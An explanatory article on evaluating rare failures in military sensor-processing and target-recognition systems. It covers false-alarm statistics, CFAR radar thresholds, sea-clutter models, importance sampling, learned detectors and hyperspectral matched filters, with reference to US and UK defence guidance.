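# How AI in military sensor systems is assessed for rare failures

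## What a sensor-processing pipeline does and what counts as reliable

Armed forces find ships, aircraft, vehicles, mines and missiles with sensors such as radar, sonar, infrared detectors and cameras. These sensors produce far more numbers than a person could read, so software turns the numbers into reports, such as the position of a vehicle or the direction of an approaching missile. The whole chain, from the raw signal to the report or to an action such as launching a decoy, is a *sensor-processing pipeline*. *Target recognition* is the part that finds objects in the data and identifies them. Engineers used to write all the rules in this software by hand, but more and more of the rules now come from machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the internal numbers of a model until its answers match a large set of labelled examples.

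Testers can measure frequent errors in such software by running it a few hundred times and counting them. *Rare failures* are errors too infrequent to count reliably in a test of affordable size. For example, a radar that scans every ten seconds completes 720 scans in a two-hour trial. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 scans has less than a 1% chance of appearing in that trial, yet a ship that runs the radar continuously will encounter it about every twelve days. The problem predates machine learning, and the best-documented failures in the field come from older, hand-written automation.

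### From echo to report

An air-surveillance radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves. If an aircraft is 30 kilometres away, a very small part of the pulse bounces off it and returns 200 microseconds later. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed of approach. The receiver sorts the returning energy into cells, one for each small interval of distance and direction, and stores the amount in each.

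Detection comes next. Every cell contains some electronic noise, and many also contain *clutter*, or returns from things other than targets, such as waves, vegetation or rocks. The software keeps the cells whose number exceeds a threshold. A burst of noise can cross the threshold, and a weak echo from a real aircraft can stay below it.

The software then has to classify what it has detected. One clue is the radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the radar's energy an object scatters back. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) combines this clue with the way the target moves, using cross-sections estimated with simulation software. According to the paper, research on recognising the intentions of military targets has no common public benchmark, so each study relies on its own specialised data.

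Tracking links the detections from one scan to the next. The software uses an aircraft's last position and speed to predict where the next echo should appear, then searches for a detection nearby. (A classifier that uses movement needs some tracking first, so the order of the stages varies.) Tracking also removes many false alarms. If a cell has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to a wind turbine, because it returns a strong echo on every scan. The pipeline's final output is a symbol on an operator's screen or a command sent directly to a weapon.

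Other sensors feed different measurements into the same kind of chain. Sonar uses sound in water. An active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, while a passive one only listens for sounds such as those of a submarine's propeller. An infrared sensor measures the heat radiation that objects give off, which depends on their temperature and surface. A hyperspectral sensor splits the light from each pixel into many narrow wavelength bands, often hundreds, and the resulting spectrum helps identify the material on the ground.

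Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received at many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite into one image, as sharp as if it came from a far longer antenna. Each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground reflects microwaves. SAR works by day and night and in nearly all weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design for recognising targets in these images to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed in 1993. In this design, a fast prescreening step discards background that obviously holds no target. A slower discrimination step then separates targets from natural clutter in the remaining regions. Finally, a classification step identifies the type of target, in enough detail to distinguish a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330.

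Anything prescreening discards never reaches the later steps, so even a very good classifier cannot make up for poor prescreening. Zhou and colleagues point out that "detection" in the early literature often meant prescreening alone, and that later writers gradually extended the term to include discrimination. Detection figures from different decades may therefore measure performance at different stages of the pipeline.

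### Detections, false alarms and base rates

To score a detector, testers run it on cells or images whose contents they already know. Each result is a true positive (a target, reported), a false negative (a target, missed), a false positive (no target, but a report) or a true negative (no target, no report). Three ratios follow from the counts:

- detection probability = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
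- false-alarm probability = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The detection probability is the chance that the system reports a real target. Machine-learning researchers call this recall or sensitivity, as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains. The false-alarm probability is the chance that one cell, pixel or image without a target produces a report. Precision is the share of reports that are correct. Operators usually care about the *false-alarm rate*, which is the number of false reports per hour, per scan or per square kilometre.

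A detector's precision depends partly on how common targets are. Suppose an aircraft photographs a large region and software cuts the pictures into 1,000,000 small squares, or chips, of which 100 contain a vehicle of interest. The detector has a detection probability of 95% and a false-alarm probability of 1%. It finds 95 of the 100 vehicles, but it also falsely reports 9,999 of the 999,900 chips without one. Only 95 of the 10,094 reports are correct, a precision of 0.94%, so an analyst has to open about 106 reported chips for each real vehicle. If each chip covers 100 by 100 metres without overlap, the false-alarm rate is about one per square kilometre.

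Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not reveal this problem. This detector is 99% accurate, but a program that never reports anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same chips. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a more extreme example of a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, which makes it 99.99999% accurate but useless.

A test set can also mask the effect of rare targets on precision. On 1,000 chips, half of them with a vehicle, the same detector returns 475 true reports and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. Detection and false-alarm probabilities can carry over from such a test to the field if the test chips resemble those in the field, but precision carries over only if targets are also equally common in both.

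The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, which removes false alarms but loses targets with them. Engineers plot this trade as a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve: each possible threshold gives one point, with the false-alarm probability on the horizontal axis and the detection probability on the vertical. For an illustration, let the detector's scores on chips without a vehicle follow a bell curve, and let a vehicle shift the whole curve upwards by just under four standard deviations. Those assumptions reproduce the 95% and 1% of the example, and a higher threshold then has these effects on the million chips:

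| False-alarm probability | Detection probability | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 0.001% | 38% | 38 | 10 | 79% |

All four rows lie in the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, the only part that matters when targets are rare. A curve can look excellent overall and still be poor in that strip.

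The best row depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm wastes hours of a diver's time. Scores that combine recall and precision into one number, such as the widely used F1 score, weigh the two equally. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the people in charge of most real missions would not.

The table also depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Its lower rows depend on the *tail* of the distribution, where the rare extreme values lie, and few tests collect enough data to check the tail's shape. According to the same guidebook, when learned models predict numerical values, their errors lack the smooth tails of a bell curve, and extreme outliers are not unusual. If extreme scores on empty chips are more common than a bell curve predicts, there could be hundreds of false reports in the last row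 instead of ten.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

In hardware engineering, equipment is reliable if it keeps running. Engineers usually measure this by the mean time between failures, which is the total operating time divided by the number of breakdowns. A radar that breaks down four times in 1,000 hours has a mean time of 250 hours. If breakdowns occur at a constant average rate, its chance of completing a ten-hour mission without one is e^(−10/250), or about 96%. This measure counts faults such as dead transmitters and overheated processors but not wrong outputs, so a radar could run for a year without a recorded failure while regularly reporting birds as aircraft.

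Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense's guidebook gives this as one reason a mean time between failures is not enough for learned systems. A model fails when it receives an input that it gets wrong. For a model, "reliable" therefore tends to mean usually right, and how often it is right depends on the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use. For example, a vehicle recogniser might err on one image in 1,000 over bare ground and one in 20 over snow. If 1% of its images show snow, it makes about 1.5 errors per 1,000 images. In a northern region where half the images show snow, the same software makes about 25.

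Averages of this kind would be less of a worry if engineers knew in which conditions a system would perform poorly. For aircraft, engineers can often predict this from physics. They know that an aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, so test pilots approach that speed with care. According to the guidebook, there is usually no comparable theory for a learned model. A small change in input can greatly change the output, and the conditions in which the model performs poorly can be scattered throughout the range instead of lying at its edge.

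Safety is a third matter. For any stated use, it depends on the whole system: the sensor, software, operator, weapon and the rules for using them. British defence standards define "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) repeats this definition. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time may be unsafe if its errors are airliners labelled hostile and the label triggers a launch, while a much less accurate one may be safe if it only chooses which images an analyst opens first. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong individual outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. Designers can also protect against a model's errors, for example by adding a monitor that switches to a simpler and more dependable method when the input appears unlike the training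 data. The monitor can also fail, so it needs its own tests.

Official definitions mix these meanings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems (tests by typical users in realistic conditions), defines "reliable" in two parts. First, reliable AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Second, it must "generate consistent and accurate outputs, can withstand errors and recover quickly" from interruptions. The first part puts a duty on testers more than it describes the system, so under a literal reading a poor system could satisfy it by going through the tests. The second part describes performance but sets no threshold for accuracy.

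In the British document, "reliable" means that the system's "behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", even if its outputs are not entirely predictable. The UK Ministry of Defence treats robustness, the ability to respond properly to inputs outside the intended design, as a separate property, whereas the American entry includes the ability to withstand errors in reliability. The ministry also states more bluntly that AI should not be expected to be reliable outside the operating conditions its designers planned for, and that even within them nobody can guarantee it will be free of errors.

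The British definition does not give a number either, but the ministry requires each project to set performance targets for its own operating conditions and to demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card produced with the ministry's research laboratory Dstl, adds that AI replacing people or an established method must perform at least as reliably as they did. That is a sensible minimum, but it assumes someone has measured the old method's rare failures. Under the official wording in *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, another card from the same set, the ministry must also review the acceptable limits regularly, particularly when a system keeps learning or moves to a new setting.

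It is unclear how much such language affects actual projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to apply them, while the department's 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

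### Noise, ignorance and confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. These scores can be used to guard against rare failures by acting on high-confidence reports and sending low-confidence ones to a person. Whether this works depends on the source of the uncertainty.

A classifier may give a vehicle a 60% chance of being a truck and a 40% chance of being a tank for different reasons, and the percentages alone don't show which reason applies. The image may be so noisy that trucks and tanks look alike in it. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. More training examples will not remove it, though a second look or a better sensor may. Or the image may be sharp but show a type of vehicle that hardly appeared in the training data. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples of the right kind do reduce it.

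A model's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called *calibration*. To check it, testers collect, say, 1,000 answers that the model gave with 90% confidence and see whether about 900 are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and a well-calibrated model can still be bad at its task. A program that gave each of the million chips a 0.01% chance of holding a vehicle would be perfectly calibrated but would find no vehicles. A model can also be well calibrated over a whole test set while being overconfident over snow and underconfident everywhere else.

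The check is also of little use for predicting how the model will handle an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the data on which it was trained. A typical classifier trained on three types of vehicle divides its confidence among those three so that the shares add up to 100%. When a fourth type appears, the shares still add up to 100% and need not be even, so the model may assign 98% to "truck". Good calibration on familiar vehicles doesn't prevent this, because the check didn't include unfamiliar ones.

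The natural response is to collect more varied data. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force says a dataset should be sound, meaning that every sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover everything the system may receive. The committee considers completeness much harder to achieve. Data on rare events are extremely difficult to gather, and only simulation can supply data on situations that have not yet happened. The Pentagon's manual at least requires testers to include some out-of-distribution examples in a dataset they withhold from the developers.

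### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose that a system passes every test. Its failure probability could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one test, and let the tests be independent. The chance of passing a single test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which a perfect record would be a 5% fluke:

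(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence after *n* tests without a failure. The confidence refers to the procedure, meaning that if the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time. The true probability may be far below the bound, but the test results cannot establish that.

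With 300 clean tests the bound is 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in a million tests, testers need about three million tests without a failure. That takes most of a year at one test every ten seconds, day and night, and more than 340 years at one live trial an hour. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4.7 million.

Testers can put a tighter bound on a detector's false alarms than on its missed targets, because images of empty ground and sea are plentiful. They can run the detector on millions of recorded images without targets, but an equally tight bound on missed targets would require millions of images with targets. The example above had only 100 vehicles. Even if the detector had found all of them, under the rule its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

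Large recorded datasets can also violate the assumption of independence. Ten thousand consecutive frames of one ship on one afternoon share the same light, sea and angle, so if the software handles the first frame correctly, it will probably handle the rest. In the worst case, all the chips cut from a scene pass or fail together, so three million chips from 300 scenes count as only 300 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 1% rather than one in a million.

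The rule also assumes representative sampling, meaning that the tests contain each condition as often as real use does. Suppose the tests leave out snow, but 5% of real missions take place over snow and the system fails on all of them. Its failure probability is then 5%, even if it has passed millions of tests over bare ground. The rule also requires *p* to stay the same across all the tests counted. Developers often retrain learned models, and strictly speaking testers must restart the count for each new version unless they can argue that the old results still apply.

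An enemy makes representative sampling even harder by partly controlling the operational profile. Suppose a target recogniser fails only on vehicles under wet camouflage netting, and such vehicles appeared in one in a million test images. An enemy who discovers this weakness will wet the netting on every vehicle.

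## Radar: setting a false-alarm rate of one in a million

Radar engineers can often calculate a false-alarm probability of one in a million rather than establish it slowly by counting failures, because receiver noise follows a known statistical law far into its tail. They choose the probability they want and solve for the detection threshold that produces it. The method fails badly when the background follows a different law, as it often does over the sea.

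### Why designers fix false alarms first

*Radar Detection Performance in Medium Grazing Angle X-band Sea-clutter* (Rosenberg and Bocquet, 2015) analyses data from Ingara, an Australian airborne radar with range cells 0.75 metres deep and a beam about 1° wide. A radar with that resolution, searching all round out to 20 kilometres, would have some 26,700 range cells in each of 360 directions, and would have to decide whether each of these 9.6 million cells contained a target on every turn. With a false-alarm probability of 10^−6 per cell, it would produce about ten false alarms per turn, which the tracking stage could mostly remove. With 10^−3 it would produce 9,600, and the tracker would find many chance alignments among them.

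Designers set the false-alarm probability before they consider detection probability. Detection depends on the target's size, distance and angle, none of which they know in advance, while false alarms depend only on the background, which the radar measures continuously. The Neyman–Pearson theorem also supports this practice, because it identifies the test with the highest detection probability for any chosen false-alarm probability. That test calculates how much more likely the measurement would be with a target than without one, and reports a target if the ratio exceeds a constant. *Estimation of False Alarm Probabilities* (Weinberg, 2004), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, applies the theorem to a radar cell, where the best test compares the power in the cell with a multiple of the noise level.

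To find the multiple, start with the noise itself. A receiver measures each echo as two components, a quarter of a cycle apart. Thermal noise makes both vary independently along a bell curve with a mean of zero. The power is the sum of their squares, and such a sum has an exponential distribution. If *I* is the power divided by its mean, then

P(*I* > *t*) = e^(−*t*)

Setting this equal to the desired false-alarm probability *P* gives the threshold:

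*T* = −ln *P*

For *P* = 10^−6, *T* is 13.8, so the radar should report a target when the power in a cell exceeds 13.8 times the mean noise power. For *P* = 10^−3, *T* is 6.9, so doubling that threshold is enough to reduce false alarms a thousandfold.

The same steepness makes the method sensitive to errors in the estimated noise level. If the true mean is 50% higher than the engineers believed, their threshold is only 9.2 times the true mean, and the false-alarm probability is 10^−4, a hundred times the design value. If the true mean is double what they believed, the probability is 10^−3. Noise and clutter change with the weather, the direction and the receiver's temperature, so a threshold set once in the factory would soon give the wrong false-alarm rate.

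### Measuring the background as the radar scans

*Constant false-alarm rate* (CFAR) detection deals with this by estimating the background separately for every cell. In the most common version, cell averaging, the software takes the average power of *N* neighbouring cells and multiplies it by a fixed number to get the threshold. It skips the cells right next to the one under test, called guard cells, because a strong target's echo can spill into them.

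The multiplier has to be larger than 13.8, because an average of a few noisy cells is itself noisy and will sometimes come out too low. Call the multiplier *a*. For any given set of neighbours, the chance of a false alarm is e^(−*a* × average). Averaging this over all the values that *N* independent, exponentially distributed neighbours can take gives

*P* = (1 + *a*/*N*)^(−*N*)

and therefore

*a* = *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1)

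With 16 neighbours and *P* = 10^−6, *a* is about 21.9. With the 56 neighbours that *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses, it would be 15.7, and it approaches 13.8 as *N* grows. The formula does not contain the mean noise power, so the false-alarm probability is the same at any noise level.

Estimating the noise from neighbouring cells makes the radar somewhat less sensitive. Weinberg also gives the detection probability for a target whose echo fluctuates from one look to the next. To detect such a target half the time at a false-alarm rate of 10^−6, a radar that knew the noise level exactly would need an average echo 19 times the noise, while one that estimates it from 16 neighbouring cells needs about 30 times.

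Using more neighbours would reduce that penalty, but some would be further from the cell under test and less likely to share its mean power. The formula holds only if they all do, and if they are independent, contain no targets and have exponentially distributed power. If a test cell lies just inside a patch of rain whose returns are ten times stronger than those outside, and only eight of its 16 neighbours are also in the rain, the average comes out too low. The false-alarm probability then rises to about 3.6 in 10,000, some 360 times the design value.

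Targets in the neighbouring cells cause the opposite error, missed detections. If one of the 16 cells contains an echo 30 times the noise, the average nearly triples and the threshold rises from about 22 to 62 times the noise. The radar would then usually miss an equally strong target in the test cell. This is a practical problem with drone swarms, because each drone raises the threshold for the others.

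Engineers have many fixes for these cases. For instance, *CFAR detection in heterogeneous K- distributed sea-clutter background* presents a method that estimates the boundaries between types of sea surface and designs a separate detector for each region. The paper reports trials on simulated data and real sea returns. Such a fix still requires a correct description of each region.

The word "constant" is also somewhat ambiguous. An average false-alarm probability of 10^−6 could mean 10^−4 at one site in a hundred and almost zero at the rest, in which case the crew at that one site would see a hundred times the advertised rate. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) analyzes this variation for radars among randomly scattered interferers or clutter. It concludes that designers should specify a range for the false-alarm probability with a stated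 confidence, because an average may not hold at a given site.

### What a wrong model of the sea costs

The exponential law works for sea clutter if the cells are large, because each cell then covers many waves, whose combined returns resemble thermal noise. With small cells, the radar starts to resolve individual waves. Rosenberg, Watts and Greco describe two processes in *Modelling the Statistics of Microwave Radar Sea Clutter*. Small ripples produce a rapidly changing return called speckle, whose power still follows the exponential law. Larger waves and swell change the mean of that speckle from place to place, and breaking waves add strong, brief spikes.

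The usual model for this is the *K-distribution*. Power within each patch of sea still follows the exponential law, but the mean power varies between patches according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. A shape parameter sets how much the mean varies. Large values make the model approach the exponential law, while small values describe spiky clutter. *Maritime surveillance radar detection performance prediction in sea clutter* (Watts, Baker and Ward, 1990) used the model to predict how well maritime radars would perform.

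The arithmetic is easiest for a shape of 1, where the mean power *x* of a patch is itself exponentially distributed. The chance of exceeding a threshold *t* in a patch is e^(−*t*/*x*), and averaging over all patches gives

P(*I* > *t*) = ∫ e^(−*x*) e^(−*t*/*x*) d*x* = 2√*t* · K₁(2√*t*)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and K₁ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that most mathematical software includes. At *t* = 13.8 the result is 0.0021. A threshold designed for one false alarm in a million cells thus produces about 2.1 per thousand, some 2,000 times too many. The 9.6-million-cell radar would report around 20,000 false targets per turn instead of ten.

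Most of these false alarms come from the bright patches. Where the sea returns four times its average power, the threshold is only about 3.5 times the local mean, and roughly one cell in 30 exceeds it. To restore a rate of one in a million over the whole sea, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 60 times the overall mean, and the radar would then miss every target whose echo falls between the old and new thresholds.

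This calculation ties the threshold to the average over the whole sea. A CFAR detector can do better when the neighbouring cells lie on the same bright wave as the test cell, because their average rises too and raises the threshold. The detector cannot correct for a spike confined to the test cell.

A shape of 1 is realistic. Rosenberg and Bocquet fitted their models to 12 days of measurements off the Australian coast. In those models, the shape for horizontally polarised radar waves ranges from about 0.4 to 11, depending on the sea, the wind direction and the viewing angle. For vertically polarised waves it is always above 16, and the exponential law has a much smaller error.

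In the horizontal case, even the K-distribution underestimated the tail, where the breaking waves are, although it matched the bulk of the measurements. The Pareto distribution fitted the tail better, and Rosenberg and Bocquet use it as a stand-in for the real sea. Compared with the Pareto, the K-distribution sets the threshold too low by up to 5 decibels, a factor of about three. The table uses their shape parameters for a moderate sea viewed upwind (2.62 for the K-distribution and 4.10 for the Pareto) to show the consequences for a single pulse, leaving out thermal noise.

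| Model used to set the threshold | Threshold for one in a million (multiples of the mean) | False alarms per million cells if the sea is Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.8 | about 950 |
| K-distribution | 34 | about 37 |
| Pareto | 87 | 1 |

All three models have the same mean, and the last two look much alike over the range where most measurements fall. The disagreement also grows towards the tail. For detecting a target half the time with ten pulses, the two models differ by 2.6 decibels in the echo strength they require at a false-alarm probability of 10^−4, and by 5.4 decibels at 10^−6. Rosenberg and Bocquet acknowledge that they extrapolate to reach the lowest probabilities, so the bottom row of the table is a better guess than the others but still partly a guess. Modellers have continued to work on this tail. Liao, Xie and Zhou (2024), in *Compound Gaussian Radar Clutter Model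 With Positive Tempered Alpha-Stable Texture*, for example, propose a version whose tail engineers can make heavier or lighter to suit the data. (Fitting a tail without any physical model behind it is harder still, and hyperspectral imagery provides the example for that.)

### Simulating an event that almost never happens

For many detectors, nobody can derive a formula like the ones above. The detector may discard the largest neighbours before averaging, or the clutter may follow a distribution that makes the integrals intractable. Engineers then use simulation instead. In a plain *Monte Carlo* simulation, a computer draws random noise from the assumed distribution, runs the detector on it and counts the false alarms.

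Estimating a false-alarm probability *P* by counting false alarms in random draws is very slow when *P* is small. After *K* draws the expected count is *KP*, and the typical random error in a count is its square root. An error of 10% therefore requires a count of about 100, which takes about 100/*P* draws. For a probability of one in a million, that is about 100 million draws for each setting of each detector.

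*Importance sampling* gets the same precision from far fewer draws, by simulating noise in which false alarms are common and then correcting for the change. Srinivasan (1999), in *Importance Sampling*, works through an example equivalent to the exponential noise and the threshold of 13.8. The steps are:

1. Replace the true noise, which has a mean of 1, with exponential noise that has a mean of 13.8. About 37% of draws now exceed the threshold, instead of one in a million.
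2. Give each draw *x* above the threshold a weight equal to its probability density under the true noise divided by its density under the replacement. Here the weight is 13.8 · e^(−*x*(1 − 1/13.8)). Draws below the threshold count as zero.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of draws.

A draw just above the threshold has a weight of about 0.00004, and one at 20 has a weight of about 0.0000001, because the true noise reaches 20 much less often. The weights exactly offset the exaggeration in the first step, so the average approaches 10^−6 as the number of draws grows. About 1,850 draws give an error of 10%, some 54,000 times fewer than sampling the true noise directly would need.

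If the replacement distribution puts noise too far above the threshold, nearly every draw gets a negligible weight, and a simulation of fixed length tends to return an estimate close to zero. This error is dangerous because it makes the detector look better than it is. A perfect replacement exists and would give the exact answer from a single draw, but engineers would need to know that answer already to construct it.

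Scaling up the noise in every cell does not make false alarms more frequent in a CFAR detector, because the detector compares the test cell with the average of its neighbours, and multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves the comparison unchanged. When Weinberg tried this on a detector with five neighbouring cells, all 15 trials of ten draws each gave an estimate of zero. Srinivasan's method raises the noise in the test cell and lowers it in the neighbours. A refinement, the g-method, simulates only the neighbours. For each simulated set, the computer calculates the exact chance that the test cell would exceed the threshold, then averages those chances. In Weinberg's trials the g-method came closest to the known answer of 10^−6, again with only ten draws per estimate.

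Physicists developed importance sampling in the 1940s and 1950s for nuclear calculations. Mitchell (1981), in *Importance Sampling Applied to Simulation of False Alarm Statistics*, brought it to radar, and Lank (1983), in *Theoretical aspects of importance sampling applied to false alarms*, estimated that it could cut the number of simulation runs from around 10^10 to around 1,000. Srinivasan (1998), in *Some Results in Importance Sampling and an Application to Detection*, instead searched for the threshold that gives a chosen false-alarm probability, which is what a designer needs to know. *Threshold Setting Method for Wideband Radar Detectors Based on Importance Sampling* does the same for detectors with no usable formula.

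The method also works for fairly elaborate detectors. In *Fast estimation of false alarm probabilities of STAP detectors*, Srinivasan and Rangaswamy (2005) applied it to a radar that combines many antennas and pulses, where each trial requires inverting a 352 × 352 matrix. They found thresholds for false-alarm probabilities down to 10^−7 with about 3,000 inversions, and the results agreed with direct calculation.

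These estimates are accurate only for the noise that the engineers assumed. If they assume exponential noise, they can confirm by importance sampling, in a couple of thousand draws, that the threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in a million. Over a sea with K-distributed clutter of shape 1, the true rate is 2,000 times higher, and running the simulation for longer would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate. Srinivasan notes that the reliability of any simulation depends on how well its equations fit the real system.

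### Learned detectors

Researchers are now training neural networks to do some or all of this work. A network can learn patterns that a comparison with an average misses, such as the shape of an echo across several cells. According to Zhou and colleagues, deep-learning systems for radar images have incorporated CFAR ideas. However, a network's output no longer follows a known distribution, so there may be no formula connecting its threshold to a false-alarm probability.

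One response is to keep the network close to a classical algorithm. *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm* (2025) uses deep unfolding, which turns each round of an existing iterative algorithm into a network layer and learns the algorithm's settings from data. The noise at the detection stage still follows a bell curve, so the usual threshold theory should still apply. However, training makes the algorithm's own estimate of the noise level unreliable, so the paper supplies a new one. The companion paper, *Parameter Convergence Radar Detector Based on VAMP Deep Unfolding* (2025), tests the result with a preset false-alarm probability of 0.01. The new detector came closest to that value and found all the targets, while other ways of setting the threshold on the same network missed it.

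That is good evidence that the correction works at a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred. An error in the noise estimate that is hard to notice at that rate can matter much more at one in a million. If noise power is exponentially distributed, for example, underestimating its mean by 20% makes the false-alarm probability 2.5 times the intended value when that value is 0.01, but about 16 times when it is 10^−6.

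*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) trains a network to detect targets when neighbouring ones hide one another, and compares it with cell averaging set to a false-alarm probability of 10^−3. Because most cells are empty, the training procedure multiplies the penalty for errors on occupied cells by ten. This pushes the network towards finding more targets, but it does not fix a false-alarm probability the way a CFAR multiplier does. The comparison also favours the network, because closely spaced targets violate the assumptions of cell averaging.

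*Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) places a neural network before the detector. The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, and it sharpens a coarse radar map of range and speed. Training penalizes the network if a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector would behave differently on the sharpened map than on a real high-resolution one. The paper acknowledges that the detector may not keep its false-alarm rate constant in practice, and presents the penalty mainly as a way to get better maps.

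The false-alarm rates set in these experiments, 0.01 and 0.001, are 10,000 and 1,000 times higher than one in a million. Importance sampling could in principle reach the lower rate, since it works for any detector that engineers can run on simulated noise. But they would have to find a replacement distribution that makes the network's false alarms common without making the weights useless. Srinivasan and Rangaswamy could find one because they knew the structure of their detector, and Weinberg warns that the search gets harder as systems become more complex.

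Testing the network on recorded clutter is a more direct check of the false-alarm rate. Measuring the rate with a 10% error takes 100 million cells, which a radar with 9.6 million cells per turn collects in about two minutes at one turn every ten seconds. The recording would have to be free of real targets, because it should produce only about 100 false alarms and a few unnoticed fishing boats could distort the count. As with other recorded data, the cells are not fully independent, and the result would apply only to the sea and afternoon recorded and the version of the network tested.

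## Hyperspectral imagery: detection thresholds when the background has heavy tails

Radar engineers know from physics how receiver noise behaves far into its tail. No physical law gives the distribution of the background in a hyperspectral image of the ground, which may include grass, gravel, rooftops and shadows. Analysts have to estimate the shape of the tail from the image itself, which often has too few pixels for them to measure the low false-alarm probabilities they want by counting false alarms.

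### Searching for a known material

*Hyperspectral Image Processing for Automatic Target Detection Applications* (Manolakis, Marden and Shaw, 2003) compares detection algorithms using data from HYDICE, an airborne hyperspectral sensor that records 210 numbers for each pixel, one for each band of wavelength from visible light into the infrared. After software corrects for sunlight and the atmosphere, each number is the fraction of light that the ground reflects in that band, and together the numbers form the pixel's spectrum. Soil, vegetation and vehicle paint have different spectra, so software can search for a material without recognising an object's shape.

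The target can be smaller than a pixel. A car that covers nine square metres could fill a pixel three metres across, but it would fill only 1% of a pixel from NASA's Hyperion satellite sensor, whose pixels are 30 metres across. The rest of that pixel's spectrum would come from the background.

To find a known material, an analyst takes its spectrum from a library and lets the software score every pixel against it. A common choice of score is the *matched filter*:

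MF(**x**) = (**s** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**) / [(**s** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**s** − **μ**)]

Here **x** is the pixel's spectrum, **s** is the target's and **μ** is the average spectrum of the background, each a column of *K* numbers, one per band. The covariance matrix Σ is a *K* × *K* table of how much each band varies in the background and how closely each pair of bands varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives little weight to differences common in the background and a lot to unusual ones. The ᵀ turns a column into a row, so that each product is a single number. Background pixels score zero on average, a pixel full of target scores about 1, and a pixel with 30% target scores about 0.3.

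Without a target spectrum, analysts can look for anything unusual. The *Reed–Xiaoli* (RX) anomaly detector scores a pixel by its squared distance from the average background, relative to the background's own variation:

RX(**x**) = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

The adaptive cosine estimator (ACE) squares the matched filter's numerator and divides the result by the product of the filter's denominator and the RX score. The ACE score depends only on the angle between the pixel's difference from the background and the target's.

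If background spectra followed a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many bands, engineers could calculate the thresholds. Matched-filter scores would follow an ordinary bell curve, and a false-alarm probability of 10^−6 would need a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above zero. RX scores would follow a chi-squared distribution. With the 144 HYDICE bands that Manolakis and colleagues kept, the average RX score would be 144, and the threshold for the same false-alarm probability would be about 240.

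Real backgrounds break this assumption, partly because a scene contains many materials with different average spectra, so one mean and one covariance matrix describe none of them well. Lighting also varies from pixel to pixel, which makes the tail heavier, much as bright and dark patches of sea do in the K-distribution. Manolakis and colleagues divided a HYDICE image into blocks to make each part more uniform, but still concluded that the Gaussian was inaccurate and that a multivariate *t*-distribution was more promising. *Generalized likelihood ratio test detector* (2020) explains that this distribution keeps the Gaussian's elliptical contours and adds one parameter, the degrees of freedom, with lower values giving a heavier tail.

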